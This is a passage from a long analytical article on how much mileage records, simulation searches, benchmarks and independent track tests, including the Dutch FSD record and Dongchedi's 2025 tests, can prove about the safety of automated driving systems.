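If "relevant incident" meant a death, the Dutch record would rule out only death rates more than about 23 times the national average. A fleet with exactly the average death rate would have had an 88% chance of driving 24 million km without a death, and even a fleet with ten times that rate would have had a 27% chance. To rule out death rates above the average, the fleet would need to drive about 543 million km without a death, which would take more than four years at its initial pace.

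The national average is only a rough benchmark. Its death count includes cyclists who fell with no other vehicle involved, while its distance excludes travel by motorcycle and moped. Counting only the 228 people who died inside passenger cars gives one death per 482 million km of car travel, but leaves out pedestrians and cyclists killed by cars. Drivers also choose when to switch the system on. *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a December 2025 post to a system-safety mailing list, warns against comparing low-risk driving with averages that include high-risk driving.

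RDW's explanation doesn't define "relevant incident", and how much the record proves depends heavily on the definition. At the American rates that Kalra and Paddock use, human drivers would have about 28 reported crashes and 11 or 12 reported injuries in 24 million km. If "relevant" covered all of these, a clean record would be strong evidence that supervised cars crash less often than that. If it covered only deaths, or only incidents serious enough for RDW to act, the record would be much weaker evidence. San Vicente (2026), in *Pas d'incidents pertinents*, describes the record as RDW not having had to intervene. NodoZone's *La RDW hace balance del FSD de Tesla en Países Bajos* (2026) points out that the system may still have made mistakes and that drivers may have had to take over.

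RDW repeated the finding in late November but, according to NodoZone, gave no figures for how far the cars had driven with the system active or how often drivers intervened. If the Dutch cars kept up their initial pace, they had driven roughly 80 million km by then. Having no incidents over that distance would lower the limit to about one incident per 27 million km.

The Dutch record also covers the car and a supervising human together, so it can't show how the system would perform without a driver. If the system alone would cause a serious crash every 800,000 km and drivers prevented nine out of ten, the combined rate would be one per 8 million km, which is at the limit the record allows. The record can't show how well drivers supervise after long use either, because 24 million km spread over 40,000 cars is only about 600 km each.

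### An unsafe car with a perfect record

Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017) stated the general problem as a lemma in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*. If each sample of driving, such as an hour, has a probability p of an accident, where p is less than 0.1, then a tester who takes 1/p independent samples has at least an e⁻² chance, or about 13.5%, of seeing no accident. This bound holds because the chance is (1 − p)^(1/p), and 1 − p ≥ e^(−2p) for small p. When p is very small, the chance is close to e⁻¹, or 37%.

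A car that has an accident every million hours on average will complete a million-hour test without one more than a third of the time. Its record will then be the same as that of a car that never has an accident, so anyone who judges by the record alone and passes the safe car must also pass the unsafe one.

Sampling can still separate the two cars under the lemma if the test is long enough. Tripling the test to 3/p samples cuts the unsafe car's chance of a clean record to 5%, consistent with the 3/n rule. But the tester has to drive several times the average distance between accidents, which is impractical for very safe cars. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues at the driver-assistance supplier Mobileye argue that society will expect automated cars to be a thousand times safer than humans, with one fatality per billion hours. At 30 miles per hour, a billion hours is 30 billion miles, so showing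 this with 95% confidence would take about 90 billion miles without a fatality.

They estimate that it would take 30 million miles to show that a car matches human drivers, about a ninth of Kalra and Paddock's figure. Their estimate is lower because they assume a human fatality rate about three times as high and count one average interval between fatalities instead of three. By their own lemma, a 30-million-mile test would often fail to detect a car that was only as safe as a human.

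All these calculations assume that the test miles resemble the miles the car will drive later. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues note that a company can build up mileage on empty roads that hardly test the driving policy. A supervised system can also accumulate mostly easy miles without any intent to mislead, because a driver who switches it off before a difficult junction keeps that junction out of the record.

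### Rare events that add up

*Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment* (Koopman and Wagner, 2020) considers a developer who records 100 million miles of driving, uses the recordings to build 10 billion miles of simulation, and checks the results with 10 million miles of road tests. An event that happens on average once every 100 million miles has a 37% chance of being absent from the recordings and a 90% chance of being absent from the road tests. One such kind of event may not matter much, but if there are many kinds, cars in service will encounter one or another of them far more often than once every 100 million miles.

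Suppose a car can fail from 1,000 causes, each arising on average once every 100 million miles. Together they produce a failure about every 100,000 miles. After 100 million miles, the developer will have seen about 632 of the causes. Even if the developer fixes all of those perfectly, the other 368 will still produce a failure about every 270,000 miles.

Fixing the causes found in testing helps much less if the same total risk comes from a million causes, each arising once every 100 billion miles. The car still fails every 100,000 miles, but 100 million miles of driving exposes only about 1,000 causes, and fixing them removes 0.1% of the failures. This is a heavy tail, in which much of the total risk comes from events that are each extremely rare. Koopman and Wagner warn that in this case a developer may be unable to afford to find enough of the unknown hazards, even when the car handles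 every known one.

The argument applies to finding and fixing faults one at a time. It doesn't undermine a simple count of crashes, because the 3/n limit covers crashes from every cause, including causes nobody has thought of. A developer facing a heavy tail can therefore still measure the overall failure rate but will find it hard to reduce. Fixing a fault in an end-to-end policy usually means retraining the policy, which may create new faults.

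### When the software changes

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues argue that if one line of the planning software changes, testing has to start again, because nobody can know whether the change introduced a new failure. Koopman and Wagner add that a developer probably couldn't afford to repeat full-scale road testing before each update.

*Tesla FSD Speed Margin Cut to 10% From 50%* (Afonso, 2026) reports that RDW approved a set of changes in November 2026, including a lower cap on how far the system may exceed speed limits. The Dutch fleet's 24 million km therefore came from an earlier version. A lower speed cap is unlikely to make crashes more frequent or more severe, so much of the old distance probably still counts as evidence. That assumption is weaker for a retrained network, because its behaviour may change well outside the situations that the retraining targeted, as it did in the *ContinualDrive*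 experiments.

Bayesian inference lets an assessor count earlier mileage as partial evidence. The assessor starts with a probability distribution over possible event rates, called a prior, and updates it as evidence arrives. *Closed-Loop Policies for Operational Tests of Safety-Critical Systems* (Morton, Wheeler and Kochenderfer, 2017) uses a gamma distribution with parameters α and β. After k events in n units of distance, α becomes α + k and β becomes β + n, so the prior works like a record of earlier events and distance. If α starts at 1 and no new events occur, the 95% upper limit on the event rate is about 3/(β + n).

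An assessor could count each kilometre driven by the old software version as some fraction w of a kilometre driven by the new one. Suppose the old version drove 24 million km without an event and the new one has driven 6 million. Full credit (w = 1) gives an upper limit of one event per 10 million km, half credit (w = 0.5) gives one per 6 million, and no credit (w = 0) gives one per 2 million. The right value of w can't be determined from the mileage alone, because it depends on how much of the car's behaviour stayed the same after the update, which the assessor has to establish by other tests.

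Even without an update, a clean record is weaker evidence of future safety than it may seem. With α equal to 1 and β equal to 24 million km, the probability of no events in the next 24 million km is only 50%.

### What conservative Bayesian inference adds

A full prior distribution is hard to defend, because nobody can say how much more likely a new policy is to cause one death per 60 million miles than one per 50 million. In conservative Bayesian inference, the assessor states something much simpler, such as a 90% probability that the fatality rate is at most a tenth of the human rate. Many distributions fit this statement. The assessor uses the one that gives the least favourable result, so the conclusion holds for all the others.

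For a fleet with no deaths so far, the least favourable distribution puts the 90% at exactly a tenth of the human rate and the remaining 10% just above the human rate. If H is the human rate, the probability after n clean miles that the fleet is no worse than human drivers is then

0.9e^(−0.1Hn) / (0.9e^(−0.1Hn) + 0.1e^(−Hn)).

At the American rate, this method reaches 95% confidence after about 76 million miles, compared with the 275 million that mileage alone requires. The reduction comes entirely from the assessor's initial 90% confidence. An assessor who starts at 50% needs about 300 million miles, more than the ordinary calculation requires. The method therefore helps only assessors who already have strong evidence of safety from elsewhere, such as simulation or track tests, and can justify the starting confidence they derive from it.

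The calculation also assumes that the rate stays constant and that deaths are independent of each other. After a death, the assessor must also assume a lowest possible rate for the system. Otherwise, the least favourable distribution puts the whole 90% at a rate of zero, which the death has disproved, and the assessor's confidence collapses. For an update, the assessor can start instead from a probability that the new version is at least as safe as the old one, but that probability too has to come from evidence other than the old mileage.

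### Whether near misses and minor crashes predict deaths

One reply to all this is that assessors needn't wait for deaths, because less serious events accumulate much faster. The figures from Kalra and Paddock show how large the difference is:

| Event | US human rate per 100 million miles | Miles without an event to show a rate no higher than this | Miles to show a 20% improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
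| Deaths | 1.09 | 275 million | 11 billion |
| Reported injuries | 77 | 3.9 million | 161 million |
| Reported crashes | 190 | 1.6 million | 65 million |

The last two columns assume 95% confidence, and the final one also assumes an 80% chance of detecting the improvement. A large customer fleet can cover the distances needed for injuries and crashes. Near misses should be even more common. Koopman and Wagner recommend that developers follow aviation's practice of monitoring near misses and correcting their causes without waiting for crashes.

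Deaths may not fall along with minor events. A driving policy could halve the human rate of every kind of crash, including fatal ones, but have a new fault that kills someone every 50 million miles. Reported crashes would fall from 190 to about 97 per 100 million miles, while deaths would rise from 1.09 to about 2.5. Someone who looked only at the crash rate would conclude that the policy had made the roads much safer. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues raise a similar doubt about disengagements, in which a test driver takes over to prevent a crash. They expect near-accidents to stop correlating with accidents in the rare, difficult cases.

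National statistics offer a partial test of whether trends in serious injuries predict trends in deaths, though only for human drivers. ETSC reports that between 2015 and 2025, recorded serious injuries rose by 33% in Sweden, 22% in Portugal and 17% in Croatia. Among the countries it compares, only Malta and the Netherlands had more road deaths per inhabitant in 2025 than in 2015. In the Netherlands, serious injuries rose by 30% and deaths by 22%. The trend in injuries would therefore have correctly predicted the direction of deaths in the Netherlands but not in Sweden.

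Some of these differences may come from better recording. ETSC notes that police records miss a larger share of minor injuries than of serious ones, and Kalra and Paddock cite an estimate that 60% of American crashes go unreported. Underreporting also distorts the faster measures, because a car that logs every bump will look worse than human drivers whose minor crashes never reach the police. The same problem affects the crash rates that makers publish.

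Testing directly whether minor crashes predict deaths for a learned driving system would require a fleet with enough deaths to compare the two. Faster measures, such as minor crashes and near misses, are meant to avoid the wait for that evidence. A single near miss can reveal a dangerous fault, but a low count doesn't rule out a rare fault that causes a fatal crash without any near misses first.

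## Simulation and automated search for failures

In a simulator, a tester can create rare events on demand. A pedestrian can step out from behind a van a million times, each time at a slightly different moment, without endangering anyone.

Testers use simulation either to find any situation in which the car fails (falsification) or to estimate how often it would fail in realistic traffic (probabilistic evaluation). A simulated crash can reveal a fault worth fixing, but it is weak evidence of risk, because the situation that caused it may almost never arise. Norden, O'Kelly and Sinha (2019), in *Efficient Black-box Assessment of Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, warn that falsification often produces collections of exotic scenarios that don't help engineers decide what to fix first. But a failure rate doesn't show which situations are dangerous, so Weng, Capito and colleagues (2021), in *A Formal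 Characterization of Black-Box System Safety Performance with Scenario Sampling*, propose mapping the set of situations within which the system almost always stays safe. The required number of failure-free runs is calculated by the same rule as the required failure-free mileage.

A fixed list of scenarios is a poor basis for either aim. Weng and colleagues note that such lists become "hackable" as systems grow more advanced, because a developer can tune the system until it passes every scenario.

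### Why random simulation is too slow

The simplest way to estimate a failure rate is to draw N scenarios at random from a model of ordinary traffic, run them and divide the number of failures by N. If each run fails with probability p, the relative error e of the estimate is typically about √((1 − p)/(Np)). The tester therefore needs about (1 − p)/(pe²) runs. For p = 10⁻⁸ and a relative error of 10%, that is about 10 billion runs, with 100 expected failures. To be 95% confident that the error is below 10%, the tester needs nearly four times as many runs.

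If each run covers 10 seconds of driving at 20 metres per second, a failure probability of 10⁻⁸ means one failure per 20 million km, and 10 billion runs amount to about 3,200 years of driving. Deaths on Dutch roads are about nine times rarer than such failures, so estimating a fatal crash rate would take about nine times as many runs.

### Multilevel splitting

Adaptive multilevel splitting reaches a rare event through a series of more common ones. It needs a continuous measure of danger, such as the shortest time to collision during a run (how long two vehicles would take to hit each other if they kept their current speed and direction). Suppose the tester counts any run with a time to collision below 0.1 seconds as a failure. The version that Norden and colleagues use then works roughly as follows:

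1. Draw 1,000 scenarios from the traffic model, run them and rank them by shortest time to collision.
2. Find the value that separates the 100 most dangerous runs from the rest, say 4 seconds. About a tenth of ordinary runs are at least this dangerous.
3. Discard the other 900 scenarios and replace them with copies of the dangerous 100.
4. Change each copy slightly at random, for example by making another car brake a little earlier, and run it again. Reject any change that takes the run back above 4 seconds, and usually reject changes that make the scenario much less likely in real traffic. Repeat this several times, so that the copies come to differ from the originals.
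5. Rank the new set, find the next cut-off and continue until the cut-off reaches 0.1 seconds. Then multiply the fractions from all the rounds.

If each of eight rounds keeps a tenth of the scenarios, the estimated probability is 0.1⁸, or 10⁻⁸, and no round requires estimating a probability below one in ten. Achieving a relative error of 10% would take about 7,200 scenarios per round if the copies were fully independent. With ten changes to each copy, the procedure would need roughly 460,000 runs instead of 10 billion.

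In practice, the copies resemble their originals, so the true number is higher. The method can also miss a whole type of failure. If all the scenarios that survive the early rounds involve cars cutting in, small changes may never produce one with a pedestrian.

### Importance sampling

In importance sampling, the tester makes dangerous conditions more common and then corrects the estimated failure rate to account for the change. Suppose a pedestrian steps out in one ordinary run in 10,000. The tester makes it happen in half of all runs and gives each failure in those runs a weight of 0.0001/0.5, or 1/5,000. If the car fails in 1% of the runs with a pedestrian, these runs contribute 0.5 × 0.01 × 1/5,000, or one in a million, to the estimated failure rate. This matches the rate of such failures in ordinary runs, but the tester sees one about every 200 runs instead of every million.

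Importance sampling works only if the tester knows where the failures are. *Certifiable Deep Importance Sampling for Rare-Event Simulation of Black-Box Systems* (Arief, Bai et al., 2021) proves that without this knowledge, the method can give an estimate that is far too low but looks reliable. To illustrate this, suppose a single number describes how another car cuts in. In ordinary traffic it follows a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the tested car crashes whenever the number is above 4 or below −3. A tester who knows only about the crashes above 4 centres the sampling there. The estimate settles at about 3 in 100,000, while the true rate is about 138 in 100,000. Crashes below −3 would turn up only about once in a trillion samples, so in practice the tester never sees them, and the estimate passes the usual statistical checks for convergence.

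Arief and colleagues address this by training a classifier to mark out a region that contains every failure, then estimating an upper limit on the failure rate. Their guarantee assumes that any scenario more extreme than a failing one also fails. A learned policy may violate this assumption, since it could handle a very hard cut-in well but misjudge a moderate one. *Test Against High-Dimensional Uncertainties* (Arief, Cen and colleagues, 2022) drops the upper limit and estimates the rate directly. This took 43 times fewer samples than random simulation at 10% relative error, and over 600 times fewer for a traffic-sign classifier. The estimate is reliable only if the classifier used to mark out the failure region has learned it accurately.

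### Searching for the most likely crash

Adaptive stress testing looks for a likely failure instead of estimating how often failures occur. A reinforcement learning agent controls simulated conditions, such as a pedestrian's path and the noise in the car's sensors. It earns a reward when the car crashes and loses points for each improbable event it used to cause the crash. Over many runs, it learns to produce crashes from fairly ordinary events. If it finds no crash, the car may be safe, or the search may have missed a failure.

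Newer tools choose their next scenario in other ways. *SPHINX* (2026) searches using evidence of how the particular policy has failed before. In *A Local Agentic AI Framework to Generate Edge Case Scenarios* (Hodge, Paterson and Alexander, 2026), one language model proposes scenarios and a second criticises them before a simulator runs them. The system then generates either variants of the scenarios that caused problems or new scenarios. It also groups failures by the conditions that triggered them, which is evidence that SOTIF calls for. The framework is for autonomous systems in general, not specifically for cars.

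### The OpenPilot study

Norden and colleagues used these methods in what they call the first independent evaluation of a complete commercial driving system. They tested OpenPilot, an open-source Level 2 system from Comma AI, on a one-kilometre stretch of motorway in CARLA with five other cars. The starting positions, the weather and the other drivers' behaviour varied, and each run lasted up to 10 seconds.

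About one run in 10,000 brought the time to collision below 0.1 seconds, which corresponds to one failure per 1,250 miles, counting extremely close calls as well as crashes. For events this rare, multilevel splitting alone reduced the variance of the estimate up to tenfold. Norden and colleagues then trained a generative model on the failures found by multilevel splitting and used that model for importance sampling. The combination needed about a hundredth as many simulations as random sampling for the same precision.

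The figure is not a crash rate for real OpenPilot cars. The simulated car had no radar, although most real ones did, and the study left out the system that monitors the driver. The result also depends on how well the traffic model and CARLA's images match real motorways.

OpenPilot was modular at the time, which made the failures easier to explain. In one crash, low sun blinded the camera. The perception software correctly reported high uncertainty about the position of the car ahead, but the planner made poor use of that estimate and accelerated into the car. The same search could have found the crash with an end-to-end policy, but there would have been no uncertainty estimate passed between modules to inspect.

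In *Lao Siji* (2026), Gao, Liu and colleagues tested a much newer version of openpilot, in which a large vision network feeds a learned planner. They ran it with its weights unchanged in 433 reconstructed real scenes, using their own code to turn its plans into motion. Openpilot scored zero in 247. Most of these failures are weak evidence about its safety as a driver assistance product, because many of the routes required turns at junctions, which it was not built to make. Only 127 of the zeros came from an at-fault collision or leaving the road. Gao and colleagues did not choose scenes in proportion to how often each situation arises, so their results can't be converted into failures per mile.

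The 2019 method needs only one number from each run, so a manufacturer could host its own policy and let a regulator run the search while keeping the weights private. An outsider would need that kind of cooperation to search for failures in FSD Supervised or Huawei ADS this way.

### Images that respond to the car

A planner that works from a list of objects needs only a simple simulator that updates their positions and speeds. A camera-driven policy needs new images at every step, rendered from wherever its last action took the car. If the car moves half a metre to the left, the cameras might see more of a pedestrian behind a van, and the next decision may depend on that. A recording can't supply this view because it shows only what the cameras saw along the path the human drove.

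Game-engine simulators such as CARLA can render a scene from any viewpoint, but their images look artificial. A driving policy may therefore fail because the scene looks unfamiliar, not because of the traffic. *DriveE2E* (2025) makes the traffic more realistic by rebuilding real junctions in CARLA and replaying vehicle movements that roadside sensors recorded there, but a game engine still renders the images.

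*ZYT-World* (2026) presents a simulator that generates its camera images. The paper requires the geometry of a scene to stay consistent between cameras, over long drives and when the car returns to a place by another route. It also requires the simulator to generate images fast enough to keep up with the driving policy.

Efficient search matters even more for camera-driven policies, because generating realistic images slows each run. *FlashDrive* (2026), which describes a method for speeding up a driving model, reports about 0.46 seconds of computing per simulated step, including image generation. At ten steps per second of driving, a 10-second run takes 46 seconds. One machine would need about eight months for the 460,000 runs of the splitting example and nearly 15,000 years for 10 billion random runs.

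### Scenes rebuilt from recordings

Neural reconstruction fits a three-dimensional model to the images from a real drive. Software can then render the scene from positions the cameras never occupied. HUGSIM does this with Gaussian splatting, which represents a scene as a large number of soft coloured blobs. AlpaSim, NVIDIA's open-source simulator, also uses reconstructed scenes by default.

These images are faithful only near the path of the original recording. According to *Argus* (2026), AlpaSim's 2026 driving challenge therefore confined the car to within 4 metres of either side of that path, in scenes of about 20 seconds on one competition track and 5.5 seconds on the other. The car could drift out of its lane or swerve around an obstacle, but it could not take a different turning.

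Other road users in the challenge repeated their recorded movements regardless of what the tested car did. Gao and colleagues found that this can penalise good driving. If the car stops on time but sets off slightly later than the human did, the recorded vehicle behind drives into it. The scoring also ignored traffic lights. A policy that ran a red light would lose points only if it hit something or left its route, so a high score is no evidence that the car stops at red lights.

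### Learned world models

A world model, here, is a neural network that generates the next camera images from the previous ones and the car's planned motion. It can simulate driving further from the recorded path than a reconstruction can. *ReSim* (2025) presents its model as a way to expose a policy to situations beyond those in human driving logs. *X-World 1.6* (2026) describes replaying known failures. The simulation starts with real footage from before the failure, then the policy drives while the model generates its camera images. Developers can repeat this after every update to check whether an old fault has returned, because retraining may change the policy's behavior where they don't expect it.

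Tesla and Huawei both use simulators of this general kind. In the replay that Elluswamy showed in 2025, a newer driving network moved over for a pedestrian. Another network, trained on Tesla's own driving recordings, generated the camera video in response to the driving network's actions. In published descriptions, Huawei's World Engine is used mainly to train the driving policy.

### When the simulator shares the policy's blind spots

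A simulator built from a company's own recordings may have the same gaps as the driving policy trained on them. If the recordings contain almost nobody in a wheelchair in the road, the policy may not recognise such a person and the simulator may not generate one. The policy would then pass every simulated test despite this fault.

How many faults the simulator misses depends on whether its errors coincide with the policy's. Suppose the policy mishandles 1% of unusual scenes and the simulator fails to show the danger in 1%. If the errors were independent, the simulator would miss a real fault in one unusual scene in 10,000, but if they came from the same gap in the data, the figure could be as high as one in 100.

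Training and testing in the same simulator makes this worse. *Xiaomi Auto World Model 2.0* (2026) used one world model to build both the scenes for training a policy and the 1,000 scenes for testing it. After training, the policy collided less and completed more scenes. The test scenes came from separate recordings, which prevents the policy from simply memorising them. But any mistake in how the world model depicts braking distances or other drivers was present in both training and testing, and the policy may have learned to rely on it.

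*FlowSim* (2026) ties the simulator to the policy even more closely. To save time, it skips generating images and predicts the internal values that the policy's vision network would compute. It is trained on that network's output from real recordings, so if the network doesn't register a thin pole, the simulated values will probably lack it too. The method can still test how later layers respond to a scene, but it is a poor way to find faults in perception.

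Simulated drivers can also make test results misleading. *Beyond Simulation* (2025) found that learned traffic models work best when they control every vehicle. In a safety test, they don't control the vehicle being tested, and the simulated drivers may react to it in ways that real drivers would not.

### Open-loop and closed-loop benchmarks

Researchers compare driving policies on public benchmarks. An open-loop test only checks the policy's plan against a recording, whereas in a closed-loop test the policy drives and its actions change what it sees next.

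NAVSIM, which works from real recordings, scores a single four-second plan. Other road users follow their recorded paths. Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?*, give the formula for its original score:

NC × DAC × (5 × TTC + 2 × C + 5 × EP)/12

NC stands for avoiding at-fault collisions, DAC for staying on the drivable area, TTC for time to collision, C for comfort and EP for progress. NC and DAC multiply everything else, so a plan that clearly fails either one scores zero. The second version adds measures such as obeying traffic lights and keeping to the lane. It also tests plans from artificially shifted positions to see whether a policy can recover after leaving the recorded path (*Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving*, 2026).

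Bench2Drive is a closed-loop benchmark with 220 short routes in CARLA, where other road users react. Its driving score is the percentage of the route completed, multiplied by a penalty for each offence: 0.5 for hitting a pedestrian, 0.6 for hitting a vehicle and 0.7 for running a red light. A car that finishes its route but hits a pedestrian still scores 50 out of 100. SparseDriveV2 has the highest driving score in Wang and colleagues' comparison, which goes up to spring 2026, at 89.15, but it completed only 70% of routes without any offence.

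More recent closed-loop benchmarks use reconstructed real scenes. Gao and colleagues ran seven models on three of them and on NAVSIM, in the most direct comparison available of how the rankings differ. Higher scores are better throughout:

| Model | NAVSIM, second version (open-loop) | AlpaSim | HUGSIM | Odyssey |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WA-JEPA | 91.7 | 0.331 | 0.461 | 36.2 |
| DrivoR | 90.1 | 0.349 | 0.322 | 24.4 |
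| AutoVLA | 89.2 | 0.185 | 0.280 | 13.6 |
| Lao Siji (retrained openpilot) | 88.7 | 0.907 | 0.460 | 49.4 |
| py123d_garage | 88.6 | 0.774 | 0.457 | 55.2 |
| openpilot as shipped | 80.5 | 0.377 | 0.182 | 11.2 |
| UniAD | not tested | 0.119 | 0.327 | 4.6 |

The three models with the best open-loop scores each failed at least half of the AlpaSim scenes. This is partly because Lao Siji and py123d_garage had been trained on other AlpaSim scenes, while the rest had never been shown images from the simulator. On HUGSIM, where none of the models had been trained, WA-JEPA matched Lao Siji and py123d_garage.

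Individual measures can also mislead. On HUGSIM, the shipped openpilot had the best collision score of all seven models because it often stalled, and a stationary car rarely hits anything. Benchmark scores also depend on the code around the network. Lao Siji's results relied heavily on hand-written code that limits its speed behind other vehicles. When Gao and colleagues removed this limit, the number of scenes with an at-fault front collision rose from 15 to 76.

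### How well the scores predict driving

Trajectory error, the distance between the planned path and the human's, is a poor guide to how well a model drives. Among seven models that Wang and colleagues compiled, UniAD had the lowest error but the second-lowest driving score on Bench2Drive. NAVSIM's original score was a much better guide. Across eight models, it had a rank correlation of 0.90 with the Bench2Drive score, where 1 would mean identical rankings.

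That result is less encouraging for safety when broken down by component. Of the four components compared, progress predicted the driving score best (0.83) and collisions predicted it worst (0.45). One reason is that all eight models scored between 97.8 and 99.5 on avoiding collisions, so there was little difference between them to measure. Another is that Bench2Drive penalises slow driving. SafeDrive, the most cautious model, had the best scores for collisions, road-keeping and time to collision but came fifth on Bench2Drive.

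The correlation is also imprecise because it is based on only eight models, and repeated Bench2Drive runs of the same model can differ by about five points. Wang and colleagues cite work from Waymo, the robotaxi company, in which open-loop error was a good predictor of closed-loop failures within one family of networks but not between families. Open-loop tests may therefore be more useful to a maker comparing versions of its own policy than to a regulator comparing systems from different makers.

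These results concern how well one benchmark predicts another. Guan and colleagues caution that even a strong correlation doesn't establish real safety, and they recommend pairing at least one benchmark based on real recordings with one in which other traffic reacts. The failure rates are also much higher than those that matter on the road. *FlashDrive*'s faster model had a collision rate of 0.15 on 100 AlpaSim clips, whereas driver assistance systems on sale have to be compared in crashes per million kilometres.

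### How an outsider could check a simulator

Norden and colleagues stress that no search method can correct for an unrealistic simulator. Automated search tends to turn up a simulator's mistakes. If cars sometimes vanish from the simulated images, the search will find crashes with vanishing cars, and engineers will notice and discard them. Mistakes that make a scene easier than reality produce no crash, so engineers have no prompt to look at them.

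An outsider could start by giving the policy real and simulated images of the same moments and comparing its plans. Agreement between the plans is necessary but not sufficient to show that the simulation is faithful. *Model-Based Policy Adaptation for Closed-Loop End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2025) took closely matching open-loop errors among three policies as confirmation that its reconstructed scenes were faithful. Yet when one of the policies, UniAD, drove in closed loop, its prediction error grew substantially the further ahead it planned. The outsider would therefore also have to compare whole drives, including some in which the car leaves the recorded path.

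Replacing the simulator while keeping everything else the same shows how far the results depend on it. *NVIDIA OmniDreams* (2026) sets up this comparison by having the same policy drive the same scenes with the same traffic, first with reconstructed images and then with images from a world model, so any consistent difference in the results comes from the images. Both simulators are NVIDIA's, however, so an outsider would learn more by adding another developer's simulator, trained on different data.

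*World Models for Robotic Manipulation* (2026), a survey of work on robot arms, recommends further checks, including whether a simulator ranks policies in the same order as reality and how often it generates impossible events, such as objects that disappear or pass through each other. Its most demanding check is whether a policy trained in the simulator learns to exploit the simulator's errors. For cars, an assessor could train a policy in the maker's simulator and test it in a different one. A large drop in performance would suggest that the policy had learned to exploit the first simulator's errors, although unfamiliar images could also contribute.

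The most convincing check of a simulator is to have it predict the results of real tests in advance. The outsider would choose scenes for a test track, the maker would submit its simulator's predictions for a fixed version of the software, and the outsider would then run the tests. As with clean mileage, even a perfect record leaves some uncertainty. If the predictions were right in all of 300 randomly chosen tests, the simulator could still be wrong in up to 1% of such scenes, at 95% confidence. That may be accurate enough for finding faults and comparing software versions, but it can't support a claim that the car fails only once in 100 million runs, because the scenes the simulator gets wrong could contain far more failures than that.

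## Track and road tests by independent organisations

Tests with real cars don't depend on the accuracy of a simulator. A consumer organisation or magazine can run them without the maker's help and put rival cars through the same situations. But each run needs a car, a crew and usually a closed road, so testers rarely do many runs.

### Dongchedi's tests in China

In July 2025, Dongchedi, ByteDance's car platform, published one of the largest independent comparisons of driver assistance systems. It put production cars through 15 staged accident situations on public roads closed for the test, with the systems switched on.

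Electrek's *Chinese real-world self-driving test* (2025) describes a test of 36 cars in six motorway situations. In the first, the car ahead suddenly changed lanes and revealed a stationary car, while traffic on the left prevented a swerve. The others involved roadworks, a truck jutting into the lane beside roadworks at night, an unlit car across two lanes at night, a car merging aggressively and a boar crossing the road. Twenty-six cars then faced nine city situations, including children running into the road, a car reversing out of a parking space and a scooter changing lanes.

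The cars in Dongchedi's test passed 44 of 183 motorway runs (24%) and 103 of 233 city runs (44%), according to ChinaEVHome's *Dongchedi's ADAS Test Sparks Heated Debate* (2025). Tesla did best. Its Model X and Model 3 each passed five of the six motorway situations. In the city, the Model X passed eight of nine and the Model 3 passed five. Results for cars with Huawei ADS varied more. On the motorway, the Aito M9 passed three of six, the M8 one of six and the M7 two of five. Electrek's *Tesla tops 2nd Chinese self-driving test, with deadly results from some brands* reports that the Luxeed R7 and Avatr 12, which also use Huawei's system, came second and third in the city.

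Tesla's two cars passed 10 of their 12 motorway runs, while the other cars together passed 34 of 171, or 20%. Luck in individual runs can't plausibly explain a gap that large, but it could easily explain smaller gaps between two cars. For example, the Model 3 and the Aito M9 together passed eight motorway runs. If those passes had fallen at random among the two cars' 12 combined runs, the Model 3 would have finished at least two ahead about 27% of the time.

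The tests covered the cars' driving, including emergency braking, but not driver monitoring. TechNode (2025) reports that the M9 had the latest version of Huawei's system and the Model 3 used the Chinese version of FSD, but gives no version numbers. Both companies have since released newer software, so the results apply to earlier versions.

### Failures, responses and criticisms

In the tests, eleven of the 26 cars hit the child mannequins that ran out in front of them. Six cars failed to turn left at a roundabout and kept circling. After a collision, many cars drove on until the test driver stopped them. On the motorway, cars often swerved towards an occupied lane before braking, which used up time they needed to stop.

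Lu Guangquan, a traffic-safety specialist whom Dongchedi interviewed, suggested that an end-to-end system might acquire such faults from its training data. If drivers in the data often ignore the priority of cars already on a roundabout, the model learns to ignore it too. An outside test can show that a car fails to give way, but it can't establish whether the training data caused this.

Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, publicised the result and said Tesla had achieved it without local training data, which Chinese restrictions had made unavailable. *Chinese Car Media Organizes ADAS Test, Triggering Safety Debate and Industry Response* (Luo, 2025) reports that Huawei's car alliance acknowledged the test but declined to comment. An executive at Voyah, a carmaker that did not take part, said the test had exposed an industry-wide weakness in recognising unusual obstacles, and called for mandatory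 national standards. Dongchedi said it had not meant to rank brands.

Critics complained that speeds and following distances differed between cars, and some alleged that testers had interfered or blocked sensors. Dongchedi maintained that conditions were standardised. Following distance matters because, at 100 km/h, an extra half-second gap gives a car another 14 metres to stop. The comparison was unfair if the testers set different gaps, but if the systems chose the gaps themselves, a short gap was part of the driving under test. Dongchedi's driver often remarked that the cars followed too closely.

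Dongchedi had faced a similar complaint in 2023, when Aito, Geely and Great Wall said its winter battery tests had used unequal conditions (Zhang, 2023, *Geely, Great Wall, and Aito Question Battery Life Tests*). Publishing the speed, gap and timing of every run would let outsiders check such claims.

Some critics also called the situations too extreme. That is a weak objection to a search for faults, which needs difficult situations. But because the situations were difficult, nobody can convert the 24% and 44% pass rates into crash rates. Openpilot's scores in reconstructed scenes can't be converted into crash rates either.

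### How much a few runs can prove

Dongchedi tested each car only once in each situation. The calculation for clean mileage also applies to repeated runs. After n passes in n independent runs, the 95% upper confidence limit on the failure rate is 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or about 26% for ten passes in ten runs. A car that hits a pedestrian in a quarter of runs could still pass all ten.

At 95% confidence, one passed run rules out only failure rates above 95%. Ruling out rates above 10% takes 29 runs without a failure, and ruling out rates above 1% takes 299. These numbers apply to one situation, so a tester with 15 situations would need nearly 4,500 runs per car to rule out failure rates above 1% in each.

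A failure is much more informative than a pass. If a car failed only once in 1,000 such encounters, the chance of seeing a failure in its only run would be 0.1%. Among 416 runs, one or two such coincidences would not be surprising, but 11 cars hitting children in the same situation can't be bad luck. Small tests are good at finding common failures. Ten runs have a 99.9% chance of exposing a fault that occurs in half of runs and a 65% chance if it occurs in one run in ten, but only about a 10% chance if it occurs in one in 100.

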